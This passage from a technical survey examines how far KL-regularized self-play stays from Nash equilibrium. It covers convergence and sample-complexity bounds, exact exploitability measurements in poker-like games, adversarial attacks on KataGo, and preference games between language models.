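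For discounted games, Cen and colleagues solve a matrix game at every state while repeatedly updating the states' values. The number of updates does not depend on the number of states. *Faster Last-iterate Convergence of Policy Optimization in Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022) proves linear convergence for a simpler method that updates policies and values together, but its learning rate can be at most (1 − γ)³/(32,000|S|). With γ = 0.99, 100 states and τ = 0.01, the error bound takes about 9 × 10¹⁶ updates to halve, so it is not a useful estimate of training time.

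### With noisy payoffs

Nayak and colleagues study a learner who controls both players and doesn't know the payoff matrix. Each query gives the learner a noisy payoff for one pair of actions. Each payoff is a linear function of d known features, so the learner has to estimate d coefficients.

In each round, their algorithm fits the payoffs by least squares and computes the regularized equilibrium of the estimated game. It then adds a bonus to uncertain payoffs, lets each player respond to the other's equilibrium policy under these optimistic estimates, and queries the resulting pairs of actions. To bring the regularized gap down to ε, it needs a number of samples of order

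min{d²/ε², d²/(βε)},

up to logarithms, where β is the temperature. The first cost is the usual one without a penalty. The second is new, and it comes from the curvature of the penalized game. A payoff error of size e shifts the softmax policy by an amount of order e/β. Near the optimum, a shift loses only β times its square, so the loss is of order e²/β. Since estimation errors fall as one over the square root of the number of samples, their squares fall as one over the number of samples.

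This fast rate concerns the regularized game. To get within ε of Nash play in the original game, the general bound requires β = ε/(2(ln m + ln n)), which leaves ε/2 for training error. The fast cost then becomes

4d²(ln m + ln n)/ε²,

which is of order 1/ε² again. The fast rate beats the usual one only when β is above ε, ignoring constants and logarithms. With ten actions per player, the bias bound is then at least 4.6ε, so the bound cannot certify a duality gap of ε at any temperature where the fast rate helps.

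Games where the bias falls exponentially are an exception, such as those whose only Nash equilibrium is a single pair of strictly best actions. In these games, the temperature only has to fall in proportion to 1/ln(1/ε), and the amount of training needed stays of order 1/ε up to logarithmic factors. The learner would need to know roughly how large the payoff gap is to choose such a temperature in advance.

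The number of actions can also matter more here than in the bias bound. If the payoffs have no common structure, every entry of the matrix needs its own feature, and d equals mn. With ten actions per player, d is 100, and with a million actions each, it is 10¹².

For games of H moves, Nayak and colleagues give sample complexities of order d³H⁶/ε² and d³H⁷/(βε). The second is lower only when β exceeds Hε, so setting the temperature β proportional to ε removes the advantage here as well.

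### With a fixed set of recorded games

A learner with only n recorded plays can't query the pairs of actions that matter most. Earlier methods therefore deliberately underestimated the payoffs of rarely seen actions, and their error fell as 1/√n. *Beyond Pessimism* omits this correction. It estimates the payoffs by least squares, solves the estimated regularized game, and proves that the regularized gap is at most of order

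C(1/τ + 1/τ³)/n.

The constant C measures how well the data cover all pairs of policies in which one player follows the regularized equilibrium and the other plays any policy. Data from equilibrium play alone are not enough, because they don't show whether an untried deviation would be profitable. If the data contain all mn action pairs equally often and the payoffs have no common structure, C is mn.

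At low temperatures the cubic term dominates, so dividing τ by ten multiplies the bound by about a thousand. With τ proportional to ε, the required number of plays grows as 1/ε⁴, which is worse than the 1/ε² of the earlier methods.

The extra plays may be an artifact of the proof. At any temperature, the equilibrium of the estimated game has a regularized gap of at most twice the largest error in any estimated payoff, because changing every payoff by at most e changes each of the two terms in the gap by at most e. The same algorithm therefore needs only 1/ε² plays if the data cover every pair of actions, which is broader coverage than the theorem requires.

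The coverage condition also depends on the equilibrium, which the learner doesn't know. *Pessimism-Free Offline Learning in General-Sum Games via KL Regularization* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) replaces it with a condition one can check in advance. The data must cover every deviation by one player while the others follow their reference policies. The error still falls as 1/n, but the bound gains a factor of e^(2/τ) for two players with payoffs between 0 and 1. This factor is about 5 × 10⁸ at τ = 0.1 and 7 × 10⁸⁶ at τ = 0.01. At a low temperature, the equilibrium can be far from the reference policies, so data collected near them may contain little information about it.

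*Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with KL Regularization* extends the 1/n rate to games of H moves, but only under a condition that simplifies to

1/τ + ln(1/α) ≤ 1/(4H²),

where α is the smallest positive probability in the reference policies. The temperature must therefore be at least 4H², although total rewards range only from 0 to H. The condition also requires α to be at least 0.78, which is impossible if a reference ever chooses between two actions. As printed, the theorem covers only references that always take a single action, and such references leave the players nothing to learn.

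### When players see only their own payoffs

Fiegel and colleagues consider two players who learn separately, each seeing the payoff of their own action after every round but not the opponent's action. With a fixed temperature τ, the policies' distance from the regularized equilibrium after T rounds is of order 1/(τ√T), while the bias is of order τ. The best temperature is therefore of order T^(−1/4), which gives a duality gap of the same order.

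Their explicit bound guarantees a root-mean-square gap of 0.1 with ten actions per player after about 1.4 billion rounds. With exact payoffs, 3,850 updates were enough.

They also prove that no method can improve on the T^(−1/4) rate if the opponent's actions stay hidden and the policies themselves have to converge. As one player approaches a mixed equilibrium, the other's actions become equally good, so players learn less from their payoffs about which policy is right. Players who only need a good average policy can keep experimenting, and their gap falls as T^(−1/2). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions* (2026) gives optimal rates for the final policy of T^(−1/3) for the expected gap and T^(−1/4) for a guarantee with high probability.

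### Lowering the temperature during training

A high temperature makes early training fast and a low one makes the final policy less biased, so it is natural to start high and lower the temperature during training. Cen and colleagues suggest this but do not work it out. With exact payoffs, a staged version follows from their theorem. At each stage, the players halve the temperature, restart from uniform policies, and train until the regularized gap is about as small as the new temperature. The number of updates roughly doubles with each stage, so all the earlier stages together take about as long as the last one. The total is still of order 1/ε up to logarithms, and the players don't have to choose ε in advance. While a new stage is running, they can keep using the policies from the previous one.

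The known guarantees are weaker when the temperature falls at every update, because the equilibrium keeps moving while the players approach it. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025) reports that such a schedule can guarantee a gap of order T^(−1/4) at every time T. A fixed low temperature gives a gap of order (ln T)/T, but only at the end of a run whose length the players chose beforehand.

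*Multi-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games with Networked Separable Interactions* (2023) proves convergence for a simpler update with a temperature of about t^(−1/6) at step t, which doesn't reach 0.01 until about step 10¹². The method needs on the order of 1/ε⁶ updates.

Fiegel and colleagues were unable to prove that their method converges with sampled payoffs when the temperature falls steadily as t^(−1/4). If a Nash policy leaves some action unused, the regularized equilibrium may approach the Nash set too slowly for their proof. They do prove convergence for a series of runs, each at a lower fixed temperature and a little more than twice as long as the one before. At the start of each new run, the players mostly use the previous run's policies, and they switch to the new ones more often as those improve. The players need a shared random number to switch at the same time.

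### Moving the reference instead

Another way to remove the bias is to keep the temperature fixed and repeatedly replace the references with the latest equilibrium policies. The exact formula for the gain from a deviation shows why this works. Let (μ, ν) be the regularized equilibrium and (μᴺ, νᴺ) any Nash equilibrium. If both players' gains from switching to their Nash policies are added up, the total cannot be negative, so

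KL(μᴺ‖μ) + KL(νᴺ‖ν) ≤ KL(μᴺ‖ρ₁) + KL(νᴺ‖ρ₂) − KL(μ‖ρ₁) − KL(ν‖ρ₂).

Unless the players stay at their reference policies, their new policies are closer than the references to every Nash equilibrium that the references can reach. In the matching pennies example at τ = 0.1, the duality gap is 0.127 at the first equilibrium, 0.028 after one reference update and 0.006 after two. With the original references, lowering the temperature to 0.01 still leaves a gap of 0.011.

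Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *NashPG*, prove that this process converges to a Nash equilibrium if the players solve each regularized game exactly and some Nash equilibrium gives every action positive probability, but they give no convergence rate. They state that the guarantee does not extend to their practical algorithm, which trains neural networks on sampled games and stops each round early. Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, contrast an older method that resets its reference and converges to Nash play with one that keeps its reference fixed and remains exploitable.

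Changing the reference defeats part of the penalty's purpose, because the penalty limits only how far play can move from the latest reference. After several changes, play can end up much further from the original reference, whether that was human moves or a pretrained model.

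## Measurements in games small enough to solve

In a small enough game, a computer can find a best response to any policy, so researchers can calculate the duality gap exactly. They have done this for regularized play in games ranging from a single choice among three actions to board games with 27 million decision points. A fixed penalty almost always leaves a positive gap, which is far below the general bound in the smallest games and hard to distinguish from errors from neural networks and incomplete training in the largest.

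### Computing an exact best response

In a game with several moves and hidden information, a program computes a best response by working backward from the end. An information state is everything a player has seen so far. At each information state, the program weights the possible situations by the probability that chance and the opponent lead there, calculates each action's average payoff, and picks the action with the highest. It then does the same for the other player.

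*Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that finds a best response in 11 to 47 seconds in five games with millions of information states. The program represents a policy by the probabilities of a player's own sequences of moves, which takes about a thousandth of the space of the full game tree. OpenSpiel, the standard software library, ran out of memory on all five games.

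In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, players cannot see each other's marks. A player who tries an occupied cell has to pick another one, except in the "abrupt" version, where the player loses the turn. Dark Hex works the same way, but the players try to connect opposite edges of a 3 × 3 board. In Liar's Dice, players make increasingly bold claims about a set of dice, some of which they cannot see.

| Game | Information states | Value to the first player | Best tabular exploitability |
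|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 0.0000002 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 0.0006 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 0.0004 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 0.0004 |
| Liar's Dice, two five-sided dice each | 15.7 million | 0.018 | not listed |

The last column gives results after 512 iterations for solvers that store a separate policy for every information state and use no fixed penalty. Payoffs range from −1 to 1. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as half the duality gap, although the formula in their description of the software omits the factor of one half.

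### The bounds for these games

Many of the experiments use magnetic mirror descent, an algorithm from *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria …* (Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues, 2022). Each update raises the probability of actions that earn more, while one penalty pulls the policy toward a reference policy (the "magnet") and another keeps it near the previous policy. In longer games, players can apply the algorithm separately at each decision. If the magnet is uniform and the policies stop changing, they form an agent quantal response equilibrium. The policy at each decision is then a softmax of the actions' payoffs in the original game, which don't include any entropy bonus from later moves.

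The bound from adding up the moves still holds. At each decision with k options, the best action beats the policy's average by at most τ ln k, and a player who deviates collects at most the sum of these amounts along the path. One can also replace ln k by the largest possible difference between entropy and min-entropy for k options, which is 0.28 nats for two options and 1.04 for nine. For uniform references, this gives a tighter ceiling:

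| Game | Most options at one decision | Payoff range | General bound on the duality gap | Tighter ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 2 | 4 | 2.1τ | 0.8τ |
| Leduc poker | 3 | 26 | 6.4τ | 2.6τ |
| Colonel Blotto, 10 coins and 3 fields | 66 | 2 | 8.4τ | 4.7τ |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 9 | 2 | 25.6τ | 11.6τ |

Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe has the largest bound even though no decision has more than nine options, because a game can take 17 attempted moves. Its general bound gives no guarantee at any temperature above 0.078, because it exceeds the payoff range.

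*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* tests piKL-hedge on Colonel Blotto, in which each player divides 10 coins among 3 fields and whoever puts more coins on a field wins it. Suppose the player with more fields earns 1 and the other loses 1. With uniform references and an infinite temperature τ, both players choose uniformly among the 66 possible divisions. The best reply, a 4-3-3 split, wins against 33 divisions, draws with 21 and loses to 12. It earns 21/66 ≈ 0.32 on average, so the duality gap is 0.64. The general bound is below 0.64 only when τ is under 0.076. Every division loses to some other division, so the Nash equilibrium must be mixed, and the gap should normally fall in proportion to the temperature.

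### Three actions at several temperatures

Holeček and Lisý use a version of rock–paper–scissors in which the payoff doubles whenever either player shows paper. Uniform play has a duality gap of 2/3 in this game, and the Nash policy shows rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. The game is small enough to solve the softmax equations numerically. With uniform references, they give:

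| τ | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Duality gap | General bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.667 | – |
| 1 | 0.306 | 0.267 | 0.427 | 0.456 | 2.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.371 | 0.205 | 0.424 | 0.079 | 0.44 |
| 0.1 | 0.386 | 0.201 | 0.413 | 0.034 | 0.22 |
| 0.05 | 0.393 | 0.200 | 0.407 | 0.016 | 0.11 |
| 0.01 | 0.399 | 0.200 | 0.401 | 0.003 | 0.02 |

Below a temperature τ of about 0.1, the gap shrinks roughly linearly with τ, and the ratio of the gap to τ approaches 0.28, as the exact shortfall identity predicts. The general bound is also linear in τ but is about eight times too high. Payoffs here range from −2 to 2, so a temperature of 0.2 corresponds to 0.05 in a game with payoffs between 0 and 1.

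### Fixed and falling temperatures

Sokota and colleagues tested magnetic mirror descent on four small games with hidden information: Kuhn poker, Dark Hex on a 2 × 2 board, Liar's Dice with four-sided dice, and Leduc poker. The games have between 54 and 9,300 nonterminal histories. The players store their policies as tables and receive exact payoffs, so function approximation adds no error, and any remaining exploitability comes from the KL penalty or from stopping early.

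They first measured exploitability at several fixed temperatures with a uniform reference. This produced policies with low exploitability.

Part of the remaining gap may be due to unfinished training, particularly at low temperatures. Sokota and colleagues set the learning rate to a tenth of the temperature. Their convergence theorem covers matrix games, but for longer games it covers a different form of the algorithm. If its rate also applied here, each update would divide the divergence from the equilibrium by 1 + τ²/10. Halving it would take about 700 updates at τ = 0.1 and 69,000 at τ = 0.01. If a low-temperature run still has a sizeable gap after a few thousand updates, the penalty may account for little of it.

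A second set of runs tested two variants, one that lowered the temperature and learning rate over time and one that let the reference trail behind the current policy. Both kept approaching a Nash equilibrium. They did about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), the classic method for solving poker-like games, but CFR+, an improved version of CFR, was the strongest overall. Holeček and Lisý know of no proof that either variant converges.

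In Leduc poker, the algorithm reached an exploitability of about 0.08 in fewer than 1,000 iterations, while F-FoReL, an earlier regularized method, had needed 200,000. If exploitability here means half the duality gap, as in OpenSpiel, the gap is 0.16 chips, or 0.6% of the 26-chip payoff range. The general bound guarantees a gap this small only if the temperature is about 0.025 chips or lower.

### Seven thousand training runs

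Rudolph and colleagues compared seven neural-network learning algorithms on their five large games. For each algorithm and game, they tried 50 combinations of settings with three random seeds each, then retrained the five best combinations with ten new seeds. Every run lasted 10 million steps.

Three of the algorithms, PPO, PPG and magnetic mirror descent, are general-purpose policy-gradient methods with an entropy bonus. The others came from research on games. The three policy-gradient methods had the lowest exploitability overall and were roughly equal. None of the specialized algorithms outperformed them, although a few came close or matched them in some games.

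One of those specialized algorithms, R-NaD, periodically resets its reference, so in theory its exploitability has no permanent floor. It still usually did worse than the methods with a fixed entropy bonus. At this length of training, the floor left by a fixed uniform reference evidently did not determine which algorithms did better.

Exploitability depended heavily on the size of the entropy bonus. Rudolph and colleagues varied the bonus's coefficient from 0.00625 to 0.4 and found the lowest average exploitability between 0.05 and 0.2. Seven popular software libraries set it between 0 and 0.01 by default. A bonus that small may explain why earlier papers reported poor results for PPO in such games.

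Smaller coefficients generally reduce the error from the penalty, but exploitability rose again at low coefficients because weakly regularized learning is slow and can cycle. The best coefficient in these runs therefore balances the penalty's error against the error from incomplete learning, and it would probably be lower with longer training. In preliminary experiments, all seven algorithms kept improving after 10 million steps.

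The software divides each action's estimated advantage by the standard deviation across the batch before adding the entropy bonus. A coefficient of 0.05 therefore acts like a temperature of 0.05 times that standard deviation, which changes during training, so one can't insert these coefficients directly into the bounds as temperatures. If the standard deviation were 1, the general bound for Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe would be 1.28, where the largest possible gap is 2.

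Rudolph and colleagues plot their exact results, but also report two numbers from a check of their code. After 10 million steps of magnetic mirror descent, the approximate exploitability was about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex. Exploitability here is half the duality gap, and it was estimated with trained opponents that may miss the best response, so the duality gaps were at least about 0.28 and 0.40. The tabular solvers got hundreds of times closer to a Nash equilibrium in the same games.

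The penalty may account for only part of that difference. A network with three layers of 512 units has to represent a policy for millions of information states, most of which it never visits in training. Training also discounted later rewards by 1% per step, while the exploitability calculation uses no discount. To isolate the penalty's effect, one could solve the regularized game with tables at the same effective temperature and subtract that solution's exploitability from the network's. The tabular solvers in the comparison don't provide that solution, because they approximate the Nash equilibrium of the original game.

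Dark Hex would be a good game in which to look for the exponential rate. Rudolph and colleagues found a deterministic strategy that always wins for the first player on the 3 × 3 board. The second player loses anyway, so at low temperatures the entropy bonus makes them choose almost evenly among all moves. Against such an opponent, any move that spoils a certain win lowers the first player's expected payoff by a definite amount. The first player's mistakes, and with them the duality gap, should therefore vanish exponentially as the temperature falls. The other four games have values strictly between −1 and 1 and probably require mixing, so their gaps should usually fall linearly.

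### The floor left by a fixed uniform reference

Holeček and Lisý infer from convergence theory, not from measurements at different temperatures, that a fixed uniform reference leaves a floor below which exploitability does not fall. The exact shortfall identity shows when this floor is positive in a matrix game. If a player's shortfall is zero, all the actions its reference permits must have the same expected payoff, because a regularized policy plays every one of them. The softmax formula then makes the policy equal to the reference. So when the references cover every action, the floor is zero only if they already form a Nash equilibrium, as uniform play does in ordinary rock–paper–scissors.

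The NashDreamer experiments provide some indirect evidence about the size of the exploitability floor. Policies were trained using magnetic mirror descent with a coefficient of 0.2, either on the real game alone or with NashDreamer, which adds practice in a learned simulation of the game. The exact duality gap in the real game was then computed from the network's policy at every information state. The test games were Leduc poker, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and a five-card version of Goofspiel, in which players bid cards for prizes.

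In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, the simulation sped up early learning, but both versions eventually settled at about the same duality gap, as expected if the penalty set the final level. However, both also used the same kind of network and the same optimizer, so they may share other errors. Runs at a second temperature would help distinguish these explanations.

In Leduc poker, a different error raised the gap. With its default settings, the learned simulation could not fully distinguish the 30 equally likely deals of the two private cards. A perfect simulation would carry ln 30 ≈ 3.4 nats of information about the deal, but this one carried about 1.5. The players therefore trained on a somewhat different game, and NashDreamer did worse than training without a simulation. Changing the loss weights raised the information to about 2.9 nats and removed most of the damage. Lowering the temperature could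 not have fixed this, because even a perfect Nash policy for the wrong game can be exploitable in the real one.

The same coefficient can represent different regularization strengths in these experiments because their payoff scales differ. Holeček and Lisý divide Leduc payoffs by 13, which reduces the payoff range from 26 to 2. For an algorithm that does not normalize advantages, a temperature of 0.2 would then be 10% of the range, compared with less than 1% in the original chips.

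### Games padded with bad actions

A uniform reference pulls the policy as strongly toward bad actions as toward good ones. *EMAgnet* (2026) tests a reference whose parameters are a slowly moving average of the network's own recent parameters, starting from a copy of the untrained network. As the policy stops playing bad actions, the reference gradually shifts probability from them to good ones.

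The benchmarks include standard games and versions with many strictly dominated strategies, which are worse than some alternative whatever the opponent does. The experiments compare the moving-average method with PPO and a uniform reference, with the penalty weight falling during training. In a biased rock–paper–scissors game, the differences were not statistically significant. In every other environment, the moving-average method had the lowest exploitability by a significant margin. It had two chances to come first in each comparison, with either its final policy or its averaged one.

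To see why dominated actions matter, one can add them to the three-action game above. Suppose each new action loses 2 against rock, paper and scissors and draws against the other new actions. A Nash player never uses them. With uniform references, solving the softmax equations gives these duality gaps:

| Dominated actions added | Gap at τ = 0.2 | Gap at τ = 0.1 | General bound at τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
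| 0 | 0.079 | 0.034 | 0.22 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.034 | 1.38 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.79 | 0.037 | 2.76 |

At τ = 0.2, adding a million dominated actions brings the exploitability gap close to its maximum of 4. The players choose a dominated action 94% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% at τ = 0.1. As τ decreases, the part of the gap caused by the added actions shrinks at the exponential rate, with a threshold set by the logarithm of their number, and the rest shrinks linearly.

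The results in *EMAgnet* fit this pattern, but they do not test the logarithm directly. The baselines lower their penalty over time, so a worse final result may reflect slow learning among many bad actions rather than the floor at a given temperature. The two methods may also differ in more than their references. According to *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games* (2026), the moving-average method uses the reversed divergence, KL(ρ‖μ), whose bound does not depend on the number of actions when the reference is fixed. A direct test would keep the reference uniform and the temperature fixed, add more and more dominated actions, and train tabular policies until they stop changing.

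### Small action sets and uniform references

A player in these games rarely has more than a few actions at a time. Kuhn poker has two, Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe up to nine and Colonel Blotto 66. The logarithm of the number of actions grows only from 0.7 to 4.2 over this range, and the games also differ in length, payoffs and the need to mix, so comparing them reveals little about how exploitability depends on the number of actions. The largest games have millions of information states, but the general bound does not depend on that number.

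The experiments cover an even narrower range of reference policies. Most use a uniform reference, which gives every good move in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe a probability of at least one in nine, so the penalty for always playing a particular move is at most 2.2 nats per decision. A learned reference might give a winning reply a probability of one in a million, and the penalty for always playing it would then be 13.8 nats. Measurements with uniform references over nine moves cannot show whether players at a given temperature would find such a reply or learn to defend against it.

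## Evidence from games too large for an exact best response

Go, Diplomacy and exchanges between language models have too many possible continuations for any program to compute an exact best response. Researchers can instead freeze a policy and train or search for an opponent that beats it. This opponent's gain is a lower bound on what a best response would gain. In Go, such opponents have beaten programs that play far better than any human. Language models trained in regularized games have mostly faced opponents not trained to exploit them, so their exploitability is largely unmeasured.

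### What a trained opponent can show

Once one player's policy is frozen, the other player (the attacker) faces an ordinary learning problem in a fixed environment. If the value of the game to the attacker is 1/2 and the attacker averages 0.7, the frozen policy has a vulnerability of at least 0.2. In a symmetric game, the attack works equally well against either side, so two copies of the policy have a duality gap of at least 0.4. In general, a win rate of w in such a game implies a gap of at least 2w − 1.

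If the game's value is unknown, one can train a separate attacker for each side. The row attacker's payoff minus the row player's payoff against the column attacker is a lower bound on the duality gap.

An attacker's failure to beat a policy doesn't put an upper bound on the policy's exploitability. For example, a policy might lose only to one particular sequence of ten moves, with 20 options at each. An attacker that starts by moving at random would find that sequence about once in 10¹³ games, and would get no reward for coming close.

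*Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports an attack on Solly, an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker. In the three-player version, a separate neural network for each seat learned to play against two frozen copies of Solly. The attacker's reward fell to about 0.25 units per round against later versions of Solly. The paper treats its results as lower bounds because a better attacker might find better exploits. The fall could mean that Solly had fewer weaknesses or that the remaining ones were harder to learn.

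More elaborate attackers also search ahead. ISMCTS-BR, from *Approximate exploitability*, combines tree search with learning. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes such searches as computationally intensive and offers MADRID, a method that needs no training and looks for situations in which a policy plays badly.

People can search for weaknesses too. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes a three-week series of games between the Stratego program Ataraxos and Pim Niemeijer, a 15-time Dutch champion. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to his play and had time to prepare between games, but he lost the series. This is stronger evidence that Ataraxos is hard to exploit than a few games against someone who isn't looking for a weakness, but another opponent might still find one.

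### Strong Go programs and weak opponents

KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent that beat it in more than 97% of games. If the players draw their colors at random, the value of the game is 1/2, so KataGo's vulnerability was at least 0.47 out of a possible 0.5. The opponent is weak at ordinary Go and loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo by getting it to form a ring-shaped group of stones, which KataGo fails to defend in time. Human experts have learned to win the same way without a computer's help.

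The attacker trained against a frozen copy of KataGo. It could query KataGo's network to predict replies, but couldn't access the weights. It first learned to beat a version that did almost no search, then moved on to stronger ones. This gave it a series of achievable goals, which it would have lacked if it had trained only against the full program.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses. The first was one KataGo's developer had already applied, adding positions from the attack to the program's training. The second was to alternate between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The third was to build a program with a different kind of neural network, a vision transformer. The table assumes that each side plays both colors equally often. A visit is one step of the program's search before a move.

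| Program under attack | Attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Lower bound on vulnerability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defense | Original | 4,096 | 97% | 0.47 |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on attack positions | New non-ring attack | 512 | 91% | 0.41 |
| Same | Fine-tuned ring attack | 4,096 | 65% | 0.15 |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on more attack positions | Further fine-tuned ring attack | 65,536 | 56% | 0.06 |
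| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Newly trained ring attack | 512 | 81% | 0.31 |
| Same | Final attacker of the nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% | none |
| Vision transformer | Fine-tuned ring attack | 65,536 | 78% | 0.28 |

An attacker's win rate of 42% gives no bound on the program's exploitability, because a copy of the program would win 50%. It is still a bad sign when the attacker is otherwise a weak player, because a strong player who could also carry out the attack would probably win more than half the time.

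In the same experiments, some searches for a winning attack failed where others succeeded. The version of KataGo trained on attack positions never lost to the original attacker, but fine-tuning that attacker raised its win rate to as much as 92%, using 8% as much computing power as the defense. The newly trained attacker in the fifth line stopped improving after 1,401 GPU-days, when it won only 4% of games against the program at 4,096 visits per move. The attacker in the sixth line won 42% of games against the same program, even when the program used 16 times as many visits.

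### How much of this comes from regularization

KataGo's Monte Carlo tree search implicitly applies the reversed KL penalty toward its own network's move probabilities. The selection rule given in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* implies that the penalty's weight is roughly an exploration constant divided by the square root of the number of visits. If the constant is 1, the weight is about 0.016 at 4,096 visits and 0.004 at 65,536.

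This weight limits the shortfall at a single decision only as measured by the program's own estimates of how good each move is, and those estimates are wrong in the positions that the attackers create. Tseng and colleagues found that their vision transformer misjudged ring-shaped groups even on small boards. They suggest that self-play may be responsible, because playing only against copies of itself gives a program little incentive to explore such positions.

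The Go results are therefore mainly evidence about learning error. They show that a program that beats every ordinary opponent can still have an enormous training error. So even when the bias from the penalty has a small bound, a policy may be very exploitable if training hasn't come close to the regularized equilibrium. The results don't show how much exploitability a given temperature causes, and KataGo's reference changes throughout training.

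### Go in 2026

In a livestream covered by 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), the Chinese champion Ke Jie said that people could beat top Go programs by playing disorderly, apparently foolish moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. Perfect play would almost certainly win with that advantage, so reliable wins against a program that had it would mean the program's exploitability was close to the maximum for the handicap game, but Ke gave no win rate. According to the attack project's page, *Adversarial policies in Go*, making programs immune to the ring attack without weakening their play is an open problem.

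A more prominent human victory came in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo by two games to one (강, 2026, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*). *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (羊城晚报, 2026) reports that Shin had a two-stone head start and five hours of thinking time, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move. A perfect player would probably win every game with two extra stones, so Shin's wins don't show that KataGo did worse than the value of the game.

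### Diplomacy with a human reference

*Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* tests piKL-hedge in no-press Diplomacy with a reference policy trained to imitate human players. The payoffs are a network's predictions of each player's share of the final score, so they range from 0 to 1. A weight of λ = 0.1 is therefore 10% of the payoff range, and λ = 0.001 is 0.1%.

In the first set of experiments, one piKL agent played against six copies of the imitation policy, with 700 games at each setting. At λ = 0.1, it predicted human moves about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With mild regularization (λ = 0.001), it scored about 5% more than unregularized search and predicted human moves about 6% more accurately.

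A second experiment drew all seven players in each game at random from a pool of eight agents. The piKL agent with λ = 0.001 had the highest average score, 32.9%, followed by an unregularized search agent with 31.3%. The standard error of each average was 0.7 percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. The imitation policy averaged 7.9%.

The exploitability theorem for piKL-hedge applies to two-player zero-sum games, so it does not cover Diplomacy, which has seven players. With more than two players, hedge algorithms in general reach only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the players' choices may depend on each other. Even at a Nash equilibrium, a player has no guaranteed payoff if several opponents change their policies together.

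Scores against a fixed pool also don't measure exploitability, as KataGo's record shows. The first experiment does give a lower bound on exploitability, but only for the imitation policy. If all seven players imitate humans, by symmetry each averages one seventh of the total, or 14.3%. A player who switches to piKL with λ = 0.1 gets about 20%, so the imitation policy has a shortfall of at least about 6 percentage points in that setting.

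In a two-player zero-sum game on the same scale, a best response with a reference probability of one in a million could gain at most 0.014 at λ = 0.001, but at λ = 0.1 the bound would give no guarantee.

In Diplomacy, a human reference has another benefit, because good play depends on how the other players behave. Bakhtin and colleagues report that DORA, which learned by self-play without human data, was superhuman in a two-player zero-sum version of the game but did poorly in the full game against six human-like agents. Their agent Diplodocus used a human reference. In a 200-game tournament with 62 human participants, two versions of it had the highest average scores among everyone who played more than two games. However, all players were anonymous during a game, so people had little chance to look for weaknesses in a particular agent.

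Chess and Go are two-player zero-sum games, so they give clearer evidence about how exploitable imitation is. In both games, search regularized toward a human-imitation model won more than 85% of its games against that model. If the players' colors were balanced, the model's vulnerability was at least 0.35. Many of the search settings that won more games also predicted human moves more accurately.

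Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026) prove in *Matching Multiple Experts* that a policy can exactly copy equilibrium players in every state they reach and still be highly exploitable, because their games contain no information about the states they avoid. An opponent who deviates can lead the imitator into those states, and in the worst case the opponent's gain grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), as fast as the total reward itself. A reference trained on expert games may therefore be least reliable in the positions that an attacker would seek out. If the equilibrium players reach every state, exact copying does recover the equilibrium.

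### Preference games between language models

Many game-theoretic methods for training language models start with a model of human preferences. Two players each use a policy to respond to the same prompt, and each player's payoff is the probability that a person would prefer that player's response. As *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) explains, the two payoffs sum to one, and both players use the same policy at the regularized equilibrium.

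The value of this game is 1/2, so a single attacker with win rate w gives a lower bound of 2w − 1 on the duality gap. *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (2025) defines a duality gap for language models and aims to minimize it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses the gap in its theory, and combines regularization toward a fine-tuned model with exploration aimed at the opponents that determine the gap.

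*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) is an early example with detailed comparisons. It trained small language models to summarize text, with a KL penalty toward a supervised fine-tuned reference model. The penalty strength, τ = 0.008, was chosen after trying values from 0.005 to 0.02. The paper's main method, Nash-MD, trains a policy against a mixture of itself and the reference model.

The experiment compared 14 models in pairs, with a larger language model, PaLM 2, as the judge. The published win rates give these lower bounds on the duality gap when both players use the policy in the first column:

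| Policy | Strongest opponent among the other 13 | Opponent's win rate | Lower bound on duality gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuned reference | Reward-model training | 99.0% | 0.98 |
| Penalized response to the reference | Reward-model training | 85.2% | 0.70 |
| Reward-model training | Nash-MD | 59.8% | 0.20 |
| Regularized self-play | Nash-MD | 59.2% | 0.18 |
| Nash-MD, best version | Another version of Nash-MD | 47.0% | 0 |

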